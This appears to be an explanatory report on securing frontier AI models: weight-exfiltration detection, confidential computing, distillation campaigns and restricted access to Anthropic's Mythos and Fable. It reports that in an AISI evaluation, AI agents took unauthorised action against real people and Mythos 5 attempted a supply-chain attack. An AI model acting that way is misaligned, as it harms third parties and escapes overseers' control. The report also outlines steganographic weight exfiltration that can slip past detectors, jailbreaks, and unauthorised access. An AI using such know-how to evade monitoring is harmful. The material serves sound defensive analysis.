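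Karvonen proposed in 2024 that a second language model look for improbable text. This would catch a server that sent out strings of numbers, but it would probably miss one that hid data in careful choices between words like "nice" and "good".

Rinberg and colleagues propose a stricter check. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token and then uses a random number to pick one. Computers generate such numbers from a starting value called a seed, so anyone who knows the seed can repeat the choice. The check works like this:

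1. The serving machine answers a customer using a known seed.
2. A separate, better-protected machine receives the request, the answer and the seed.
3. It runs the same model over the finished answer, which is quicker than writing the answer from scratch.
4. For each token, it calculates whether an honest server with that seed could have picked it, and raises an alarm if too many tokens look wrong.

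Honest servers don't always produce the same text, because different chips round numbers slightly differently. But Rinberg and colleagues found that with the seed fixed, usually only one token was plausible at each position, and at most three, which leaves a thief very little room to hide data in the text.

In tests on open-weight models of up to 30 billion parameters, the check cut the information a thief could send unnoticed to less than 0.5% of the maximum in the best case. Rinberg and colleagues calculate that, for a 1 TB model and a service that sends out 1 TB a day, this raises the minimum time to steal the model from about a day to more than 200 days. At the same fraction, the minimum would be about 50 days for the busier service above, which sends out 4 TB a day. The delay matters because a stolen model loses much of its value once its developer and rivals have released better ones.

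The method detects servers that depart from the model's normal behaviour, so it would not catch a model that leaked its own weights as part of that behaviour. The checking machine also needs a copy of the weights, which must itself be guarded. An attacker who leaks the weights slowly enough can also avoid detection. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) describes a version that staff can consult after every response without false alarms accumulating. It quickly caught attackers who ignored the seed, but some who took account of the seed and hid only a few hundredths of a bit in each token escaped detection for at least 250 responses.

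At 0.03 bits per token, even a thief who used all trillion tokens a day would need about nine months to steal 1 TB. But a 256-bit encryption key would take only about 8,500 tokens, which a server could send in a few dozen answers. A thief who had already copied the encrypted weights from storage could then decrypt them. The developer therefore has to keep the key where even a hacked server can't read it.

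### What confidential computing adds

Confidential computing uses hardware that is meant to let a developer run its model on another company's machines without that company being able to read the model. The developer sends the weights in encrypted form. Before releasing the key, it requires the machine to prove, with a secret built into the hardware, that it is genuine and is running approved software. The machine then decrypts the weights only in a protected area that the operating system and the cloud company's administrators can't read.

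This greatly helps protect copies in other firms' data centres, because a dishonest administrator, or a hacker with full control of the operating system, would find only encrypted data. It also makes steganography harder, because a server with altered software would fail the proof and never receive the key.

But Thiergart and colleagues, writing in March 2026, find that current chips fall short of SL5. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, part of the protection depends on the ordinary processor in the same server, so a weakness there could expose the weights. Manufacturers also don't promise protection against physical attacks, such as attaching probes to the circuit board, which is a problem when the machine is in somebody else's building.

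The same paper describes a subtler problem. An attacker may be able to send out the weights by combining several approved operations that are each harmless alone. A research design called Ascend-CC addresses this by checking the order of the operations as well as the operations themselves. Developers could instead restrict their chips to a few larger programs that they have checked in advance, though this would make the software harder to write. Chip makers need years to add new security features, so developers have to request any feature they want in 2029 well before then.

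Confidential computing also does not inspect or restrict outgoing answers. If the approved software has a flaw, or an insider has hidden malicious code in it, the hardware will correctly confirm that the approved software is running while the data leaks.

### Why API controls depend on the file

A developer's controls on its API work only while nobody else has a copy of the weights. Even if a developer checks the identity of every biologist who wants to use its strongest model, a single stolen copy lets other people avoid the check, and the developer can't get the copy back. Protecting the file is therefore worth spending a lot on, even if the protection only makes a theft take months instead of minutes.

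Guarding the file doesn't restrict people who have permission to use the model. An employee may have internal tools with fewer restrictions than the public product, which is why Anthropic recommends controls on insiders as well as thieves. A corporate customer can collect enough of the model's answers to train its own model, which is called distillation. Caps on traffic and checks for hidden data wouldn't catch this, because each answer is exactly what a server working as intended would send.

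## Copying a model's abilities through its API

A company that can't get a model's weights can still send the model millions of requests and train its own model on the answers, which is called distillation. Developers regularly distil their own models. Google, for example, distils its Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models to offer customers something faster and cheaper (Toner 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). Academics also distil commercial models, and developers mostly don't mind as long as nobody builds a competing product. But American developers object when rivals distil their models on a huge scale, using accounts opened under false names.

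### The accusations of February 2026

On 12 February 2026 OpenAI sent the House select committee on China a memo accusing the Chinese company DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories, according to the Taipei Times (2026). OpenAI said that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had reached its models through outside services that hid where the requests came from, and that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect the models' answers automatically. DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, did not immediately reply to Reuters' request for comment, according to The News.

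Eleven days later, Anthropic published a more detailed account, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so the three used resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers.

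MiniMax had over 13 million of the exchanges, mostly about coding and using software tools. Moonshot's 3.4 million also covered data analysis, computer vision and agents that operate a computer. DeepSeek had only about 150,000, but they included unusual requests for Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, grade answers against a marking scheme, and produce "censorship-safe" versions of politically sensitive questions.

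Most of the requests would have looked harmless individually. Anthropic noticed the campaigns because hundreds of accounts sent tens of thousands of variations on the same request. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and synchronized their traffic. Metadata from Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of its senior staff. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

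Google also reported a campaign that month, involving 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to Lawfare.

### Larger campaigns since then

Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports that in June Anthropic accused Alibaba of conducting 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. In September, Anthropic gave a much higher figure for Alibaba, covering May to July, and figures for four other companies. The table uses the counts in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

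| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | over 3,500 at the daily peak | Reasoning, coding, long tasks |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 5,380 in one network | Reasoning |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | – | Reasoning |
| Zhipu, also called Z.AI | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day operation | Reasoning, data cleaning, hacking skills |
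| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | Coding sessions |

These add up to about 190 million exchanges, roughly twelve times the February total. On its busiest days Alibaba sent nearly 3 million, or about 850 per account. That is a lot for one person typing, but a company running a few agents could easily send as many, so a per-account request limit would not have separated Alibaba from ordinary business customers.

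Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded their customers' requests to Claude, presented Claude's answers as their own models' output, and collected exchanges for training. One user, probably affiliated with the Chinese army, thought he was using Moonshot's Kimi model when he submitted surveillance-camera data about a single person. SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought transcripts from data vendors. Such purchases are especially hard for Anthropic to stop, because the person who asked the questions may have been a legitimate customer.

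Nearly all these figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses. A joint advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), supports the general picture. It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.AI and a sixth company, StepFun.

The advisory is unreliable on some details, though. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but Anthropic didn't release Sonnet 4.5 until September 2025. One of the models that Moonshot supposedly extracted, GPT-oss-20b, is open-weight, so Moonshot could use it freely.

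According to a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai, the accusations extend an older American narrative about stolen intellectual property, and the US is likely to use them to justify export controls and sanctions aimed more directly at models and algorithms.

### What a student model learns from text

Three Google researchers, Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean, described the original method in 2015. The larger model is called the teacher and the smaller one the student. If *p*(*v*) is the teacher's probability that the next token is *v*, and *q*(*v*) is the student's, training adjusts the student to reduce this loss, summed over every token the model could choose:

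L<sub>full</sub> = −Σ<sub>v</sub> *p*(*v*) log *q*(*v*)

The loss is lowest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. Hinton and colleagues also flattened both sets of probabilities during training so that the student would learn more from the options the teacher gave low probabilities.

An API usually returns only the text, so the student sees which token the teacher picked but not the probabilities behind the choice. If the teacher picked token *v*\*, the loss becomes:

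L<sub>text</sub> = −log *q*(*v*\*)

Suppose the teacher model is completing the sentence "The film was" and gives "good" a probability of 50%, "great" 30% and "dull" 20%. A student model trained on the full probabilities gets all three numbers. A student trained only on text sees one word per answer, perhaps "good", and would need about 230 answers to this prompt to estimate the 30% to within about three percentage points. Averaged over many answers, the loss from training on text equals the loss from training on the full probabilities, so the student learns the same thing from text but with much more noise. It can make up for this by learning from many similar prompts.

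Some APIs used to reveal more. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the last layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20. In its last step, a language model multiplies a list of *d* numbers, *h*, by a matrix *W* to get a score for every token:

*z* = *Wh*

The list of scores, *z*, may have 100,000 entries, but it is calculated from only *d* numbers, so the lists for different prompts all lie in a space of *d* dimensions. The researchers reconstructed the scores from the probabilities that the API returned. Once they had more than *d* lists, they could work out *d*, which was 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage. They could then work out *W*, apart from an unknown change of coordinates.

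OpenAI's API made the attack cheap by letting customers adjust the odds of particular tokens and see how the probabilities changed. After the researchers reported the attack, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs, and OpenAI stopped showing the effect of these adjustments. The attack did not extract the deeper layers, which do most of a model's computation.

Distillation is most useful for copying skills that are visible in a model's answers, such as writing code, using tools and working through a problem step by step. In coding and mathematics, the student model's developer can also run the code or check the result, and discard bad answers before training. Distillation doesn't recover the original model's weights, and Toner stresses that nobody can steal a whole model this way.

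A teacher model can also do work other than writing examples. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes developers using a stronger model to clean their training data and grade the student's attempts. Grading is valuable because it lets the student practise on its own solutions instead of imitating another model's. This is probably why DeepSeek wanted Claude to apply a marking scheme.

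Distillation works less well for anything that the questions didn't cover or that the student model is too small to learn. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios conceded in an April 2026 memo that the copies don't have the full capabilities of American models, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

The teacher's safeguards don't transfer well. Some, such as filters that block dangerous requests, are separate from the model, so the student never receives them. Refusals could be copied in principle, but a company collecting useful answers has little reason to train on them. Based on its own experiments, Anthropic reports that distilling general reasoning can help a student with dangerous tasks in biology or hacking, even if the exchanges contain little about either subject. If so, a filter that blocks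 only dangerous questions would not keep those abilities from a rival.

### What a campaign costs

Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimated that the 16 million exchanges reported in February contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, according to CNAS. That is about 9,400 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. If Alibaba's exchanges were of similar length, its campaign came to:

151 million × 9,400 to 25,000 ≈ 1.4 to 3.8 trillion tokens

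Alibaba targeted Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, for which Anthropic charged $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. Coding tasks usually use far more input than output. If a fifth of the tokens were output, the average price was $9 per million, and the campaign would have cost $13 million to $34 million. If all the tokens were output, the campaign would have cost at most about $94 million.

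Alibaba may well have paid less. The NSA, CISA and FBI describe Chinese companies buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among developers, and Anthropic describes resellers using stolen credit cards and API keys.

It is fairer to compare the $34 million cost of the answers with the cost of getting the same data in other ways than with the cost of a training run, because Alibaba still has to pay for its own run. Paying experts even $10 for each of 151 million worked solutions would cost $1.5 billion, and CNAS notes that China's industry for this kind of expert data is relatively undeveloped. The answers would add about 7% to the cost of a $500 million training run. CNAS puts the cost of a frontier run at hundreds of millions of dollars today and cites a projection by Epoch AI that it will pass $1 billion by 2027.

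The three agencies call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. But at the prices above, the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February would have cost less than $100,000. DeepSeek may have taken much more from other American companies, though the advisory gives no total that would show how misleading the $5.6 million figure is.

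### How much distillation explains

According to the joint advisory, distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' AI model development. Yusuf Mahmood testified to the House select committee that DeepSeek used a distillation attack to create R1, the model that made it famous in early 2025. Toner thinks distillation is unlikely to be the main reason Chinese developers keep up. Kyle Chan, who also testified to the committee, points to original research that Chinese laboratories have published and American researchers have recognised.

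CNAS bases its argument on the volume of data collected. Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek trained R1 on 6.4 billion tokens of example answers, and CNAS says February's exchanges would exceed this by orders of magnitude even if divided among the three companies. An equal division would give each company 50 to 133 billion tokens, or about 8 to 21 times R1's examples. But MiniMax collected perhaps 120 to 325 billion tokens, while DeepSeek collected about 1.4 to 3.8 billion, less than it had used for R1. Anthropic's July figures for DeepSeek are about 80 times higher, so the argument is stronger for DeepSeek's newer models.

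CNAS also argues that competitive companies wouldn't put this much effort into distillation if it didn't work. That is convincing evidence that distillation helps, but a company would do the same for a modest improvement if the model's answers were cheap enough.

Z.AI missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5, partly because American safeguards against distillation had improved, according to a person familiar with the matter quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The same person expected the new chip rule to push the release into early 2027 or later. This is one anonymous account of one model, but it suggests that Z.AI relied on answers from American models enough to lose some time without them. Z.AI still released a different model, GLM-5.4, in November.

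An earlier Z.AI model, GLM-5.3, shows why the two sides disagree. *GLM-5.3*, an article in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, credits the model's abilities mainly to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training rewards the attempts that succeed. Z.AI said it had used more tasks and more computing power for this training. The article argues that a company can't simply distil the practice tasks or the systems needed to run them at scale.

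A company can, however, ask Claude to help build them. Anthropic reports that Zhipu used Claude to write tasks, solve them and set up the tests, and that Alibaba used it to develop its training environments. This weakens the newsletter's objection, but calling it "distillation" stretches the word. An engineer who uses Claude to write training software is doing what many of Anthropic's ordinary customers do, and the resulting model may never be trained on Claude's answers.

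Moonshot's Kimi K3 is the hardest case to explain for people who think distillation matters little. DW reports that in July 2026 it rivalled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on important benchmarks, and the joint advisory says Moonshot trained it on a significant amount of Fable 5 data. But Fable 5 had been public only since June, so Moonshot must have done most of the work on K3 before then, perhaps with help from older Claude models. Fable 5's answers could have improved the last weeks of K3's training.

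To measure how much distillation helps Chinese developers, someone would have to train the same large model twice, once with the distilled data and once without. CNAS points out that no outside analyst has the data or the hundreds of millions of dollars needed. The evidence so far is consistent with distillation saving Chinese developers months of work and a good deal of computing power in the later stages of training, but it doesn't show that they need distillation to build strong models.

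Chinese companies see American models' answers as a way to offset their shortage of chips, according to a Reuters review of more than 300 documents, published in Deccan Chronicle as *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026). The American models run on American companies' chips, so a Chinese developer that uses their answers benefits from computing power it didn't have to rent or smuggle. The developer still needs its own chips to train on the answers, which is why Anthropic regards distillation as a further reason for export controls.

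### Making answers harder to copy

Anthropic responded first with account checks and detection. It tightened verification in the programmes for students, security researchers and start-ups, which people most often abused to open false accounts. It now tries to link suspicious accounts to an organisation before acting, because a reseller quickly replaces any account that Anthropic bans. If a user seems to be reselling Claude or operating from an unsupported country such as China, Anthropic can demand proof of identity and ban the user if they don't provide it.

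Another response is to show less of the model's reasoning. A model learns much more from training on worked solutions than on final answers alone, so Claude now gives a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text. The Chinese companies still found ways to recover some of the full text. With Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new API accounts from changing earlier parts of a conversation that contains reasoning.

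These measures also burden honest customers. A developer who wants to know why an agent made a mistake has only the summary, and software that edits old messages to save space may stop working. A researcher who tests a model on thousands of similar questions can look much like a company distilling it. Toner expects many possible measures to flag legitimate users by mistake. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that distillation's legitimate uses make the balance particularly hard to strike.

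The joint advisory recommends, more worryingly, that providers "subtly alter" answers to suspected distillers so that the answers are less useful for training. This could work well against a company that collects millions of answers and can't check them all. But if a provider wrongly suspects a customer, that customer gets worse code or analysis without knowing it, and so can't complain as they could if their account had been closed.

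Safeguards can also push distillers towards another model. Zhipu first tried to copy Fable's hacking skills. When Anthropic's protections got in the way, it switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and to another American company's best model, because it thought their safeguards were weaker. A developer therefore gains less from protecting one model if a similar one is easier to copy.

Sharing information between companies should help with this, and American laboratories have begun to do it. But CNAS finds that if a company splits its requests among OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon, privacy promises and legal limits prevent the three from combining what they see. Amazon, for example, tells cloud customers that it doesn't share their requests or the answers with the model's developer. A hospital or bank may have chosen Amazon for that reason.

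The US government has mostly issued warnings so far. In his memo of 23 April, Kratsios promised to help companies defend themselves and to hold foreign distillers accountable. He also said that the abilities of distilled models may not last as detection improves, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The State Department told its diplomats to raise the issue abroad, and the joint advisory followed in September.

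Congress is considering stronger measures. In April, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The bill would use export controls and sanctions against foreign companies that systematically copy American models. The Center for Data Innovation warns that a badly written law could criminalise ordinary academic testing, or stop American developers from using distillation while foreign developers continue to use it.

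### Terms of service

Distillation doesn't take a file, although the bill's title refers to "theft". Anthropic still has the weights, and its servers sent each answer in response to a request. Someone who pays with a stolen credit card or uses a stolen API key commits a crime, whatever the answers are for. If a company uses a paid account, the case against it is mainly that it broke a contract. According to Toner, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all treated the campaigns as breaches of their terms of service, because the companies behind them were training competing models.

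A developer could argue that the company stole trade secrets. Toner thinks this might apply if distillation let a rival recreate the developer's training data. But American trade-secret law allows people to work out how a product was made by studying it, and the developer would have to explain how answers it sold to customers were still secret. US copyright law probably doesn't help much either, since it generally protects only what a human has written.

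Contract law gives Anthropic the right to close the accounts, which it has done. It could also sue for damages, but it would have to prove who was behind thousands of false names and then collect from a company in China.

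## Restricting who may use a model: Claude Mythos Preview

Closing a distiller's account limits how much the distiller can copy, because copying takes many answers. A hacker may need only one good answer, so it makes more sense to decide beforehand who may have an account. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which it said could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people.

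### Who got access

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, names eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They were to use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems and open-source software, and to share what they learned where they could. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, an average of about $2 million per organisation. After that, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, five times the price of Claude Opus.

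The model had already found thousands of serious flaws. One, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it.

Anthropic chose the participants. It discussed the model with US officials but did not say they had approved the list. In June it added about 150 organisations after working for several weeks with existing partners, the security industry and the US government, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The new participants had to meet security requirements. Many ran power, water, healthcare or communications systems, and the Financial Times reported that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had also received access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic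 expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

### One model, two products

On 9 June Anthropic released the same underlying model to the public as Claude Fable 5 and to Glasswing participants as Claude Mythos 5. Fable has classifiers, separate AI systems that look for misuse and stop the main model from responding. When they flag a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or one that looks like part of a distillation campaign, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and Anthropic tells the user. Glasswing participants got Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity blocks.

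A developer can sell one model in two versions like this only while it controls the weights. Both versions use the same file, so anyone who stole it would get Mythos.

OpenAI had a similar arrangement. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes the company vetting security researchers and organisations before giving them models that could speed up their defensive work. Blockport's *Anthropic, OpenAI Limit Access After Models Find Exploits* reports that OpenAI restricted one such model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to vetted users. The main difference was that Anthropic sold the public nothing as capable as Mythos Preview for two months, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was widely available by June. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had measured some of its largest jumps in hacking ability on Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Restricting Mythos Preview therefore never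 kept people from every model of roughly that strength, though GPT-5.5 had safeguards of its own.

### Checking the customer

Anthropic replaced its hand-picked list with an application process in October. Its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers, each loosening the safeguards on the company's best models by a different amount.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who may apply | Approved users |
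|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 |

An individual may have to show a passport or similar document and take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, a testing firm also needs evidence of its work, such as an accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A small firm without these can instead show that it has been registered for at least a year, has two certified testers and has recently done work for a client.

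These checks are good at excluding people who can't prove who they are, and they let Anthropic identify whom to pursue if something goes wrong. They are less useful for predicting what a customer will do. Anthropic asks a company's own testers to confirm that someone with authority over each system approved the test beforehand, but it can't easily check with every system's owner.

Anthropic also looks at who owns a customer. Since September 2025 it has refused to serve companies more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in countries where it doesn't sell, such as China. A Shanghai company's subsidiary in Singapore is ineligible even if all its staff and computers are in Singapore and the computers would pass a signal-delay check. But the rule works only if Anthropic discovers who the owner is, and the distillers described in the previous section got around it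 with resellers and false names.

### Mistakes in both directions

A request to find a program's flaws looks the same whether it comes from the program's author or an attacker, so a classifier usually can't distinguish the two. Anthropic therefore set Fable's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, and reported that the classifiers interrupted fewer than 5% of sessions.

That is still a lot of interruptions. Suppose one session in 10,000 is an attempted attack, and the classifiers catch 99% of attacks while interrupting 5% of all sessions. In a million sessions, they would stop 99 attacks, miss one and interrupt 50,000 sessions, or about 500 for each attack stopped. That many interruptions may be justified if the attacks are serious, but it explains why honest users complained.

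When a model fails to block a harmful request, the cause is usually a jailbreak, which is a prompt that gets past its safeguards. Most jailbreaks unlock one particular behaviour, but a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, so an attacker could reuse it for many tasks. Before the release, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours trying to win a bounty for a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 and found none, although AISI made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic expects someone to find one eventually, but hopes to make the search slow and expensive enough that it can notice the attempts.

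Anthropic needs records to notice an attacker who splits a job into harmless-looking pieces and sends them in separate conversations, because a classifier examining one conversation may miss the attack. With Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic began requiring business customers to let it keep their requests and the models' answers for 30 days. This is unwelcome to customers whose provider had agreed to store nothing. For them, Anthropic is preparing a system that runs the same automated checks on records kept in the customer's own infrastructure, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Until that system is ready, some customers who already have an exemption can keep it, so Anthropic has fewer records of what they do.

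### The June shutdown

Amazon researchers found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying several software flaws and, in one case, writing code to exploit one. On Friday 12 June, three days after the model came out, Anthropic received a US government order at 5:21 pm to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, "whether inside or outside the United States", including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

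Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality as they logged in. Checking a company's ownership or headquarters would not have been enough, because the order barred, for example, a French programmer working at an American bank. Anthropic therefore switched both models off for everybody.

Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's note to clients, calls this the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model. The firm advised companies to look for software that calls the models automatically, since a foreign employee might use Fable through a sales tool without knowing it. Treating such use as an export is a much broader reading of the term than the one in the Bureau of Industry and Security's older opinions on hosted software.

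The case for the order looks weak in hindsight. Anthropic tested other models and found that all of them could produce the same exploit, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this result, though it says it reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon over the following two weeks. On the day of the order, the government had given Anthropic only verbal evidence. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts more ordinary programming. The government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable came back the next day.

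By then the government had more say over who could use these models. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, and US officials now help review every application for Specialized Access. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the settlement a fragile truce.

The shutdown did show that a provider can withdraw access on a large scale, since Anthropic turned off a model it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

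### Getting in without approval

The restrictions on access to Mythos Preview failed on the first day, at least in a small way. Reuters' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) says that a handful of people in a private online forum got into the model on 7 April and had been using it regularly since. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. According to Fortune (2026), the group used this person's access and guessed the model's location based on Anthropic's past practices, which an earlier leak at the training-data company Mercor had revealed.

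Bloomberg found that the group had not used Mythos for hacking. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems and had no evidence of any effect on its own systems. It had not denied the account, and Bloomberg had seen documentation, so the report is probably broadly correct. The group needed only a connection that Anthropic's servers accepted, not the model's weights, and the company apparently did not notice the unauthorized use for two weeks.

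More ordinary leaks work in much the same way. Software usually identifies itself to an API with a key, a long string of characters that works for anyone who has it. An employee can sell the key or accidentally leave it in a public file. Anthropic requires organisations in its programme to replace keys at least every seven days, which limits how long a stolen key works. From 15 December 2026, it will stop accepting such keys even at the lowest tier, and customers' systems will have to prove their identity in other ways.

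Better keys don't help if an approved customer passes on requests for somebody else. A security firm could send a stranger's question to Mythos from a properly verified account and return the answer. Anthropic tries to limit this with resale rules, under which a firm needs separate approval to serve clients with the model, its staff must review the work, and the clients may not prompt the model or see its raw answers. Anthropic does not yet approve products in which customers can write their own prompts. To enforce these rules, it has to recognise from its records that an account is doing work for someone else. That was possible with distillation, where resellers ran thousands of accounts and sent millions of similar requests, but a stranger who wants one exploit leaves far less evidence in the records.

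An approved customer can also lose control of the model itself. AISI disclosed that during one of its routine hacking evaluations, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that others will install). Stricter vetting would not have prevented this, because AISI was about as trustworthy a customer as Anthropic could have found.

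### Who may defend themselves

Tech Brew (2026) pointed out that the forum group had access to Mythos before CISA, the US government's civilian cyber-defence agency. To people who think a company shouldn't choose who gets such a model, this was an embarrassing example of the problem. A hospital without access faces the same attackers as a bank that has it. Axios reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access.

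Anthropic's choices were mostly sensible. A flaw in Windows or Linux affects far more people than one in a hospital's booking system, and when Microsoft fixes Windows, the hospital benefits too. It is hard to think of a much better way to fill about 50 places. The company also had to act before any government had a process for choosing. But it was deciding which firms could secure their products first, and three of the companies it chose, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also sell Claude to their cloud customers. Rejected applicants to the new programme can reapply after seven days, but Anthropic handles those applications too.

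The June order counts against having officials decide instead, because it came without specific reasons and cut off approved defenders along with everyone else. Anthropic says governments should be able to block unsafe releases under a transparent legal process, and it has suggested that an independent body might eventually run projects like Glasswing. An independent body seems better than either arrangement so far, provided it could decide within days, since Anthropic aims to answer Defense Access applications in two days.

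The loss to excluded defenders depends on what Mythos could do that other models couldn't. Epoch AI's June 2026 review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but a less clear practical gain in finding them. Defenders mainly need to find and fix flaws, and they could do much of that with models already on sale. CyberScoop reports that users of Claude Security, a product then based on the public Opus 4.8, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Working exploits still help defenders decide which flaws to fix first when they can't fix them all. But if Epoch AI is right, the restriction mostly withheld the ability that attackers wanted.

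### How long the gate matters

Restricting who may use one company's model delays attackers until somebody publishes the weights of an equally capable model. After that, attackers can use the published model with as little supervision as they would have with a stolen copy. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* calls the interval preparation time for defenders.

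Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in general ability. For each open-weight model, he found the day a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a combined index. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published on 4 November, matched a Claude model released 64 days earlier. By 3 December, with no better open-weight model available, the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. These figures leave out models that companies have built but not released, so the best open-weight models are further behind the best models in existence. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of four months for the first part of 2026.

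Open-weight models seem to be further behind in hacking. AISI tested GLM-5.2, which Z.AI released in June 2026, on 70 short tasks and on simulated company networks. A complete attack on one of the networks has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 did about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, but on the networks it only matched Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI trusts the network result less because it tested fewer networks than short tasks. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also put GLM-5.2's hacking ability level with Opus 4.6. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports Epoch AI's October result for Z.AI's next model, GLM-5.3.

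| Measured by | Open-weight model | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | General | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Average of the best | General | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so its figures suggest the gap has narrowed. It warned that these figures were not a forecast of whether open-weight models would soon match the jump Mythos Preview had made. If Mythos was seven months ahead of the trend, and open-weight models stayed on the trend with the usual lag of 4 to 7 months, they would have needed 11 to 14 months to match it.

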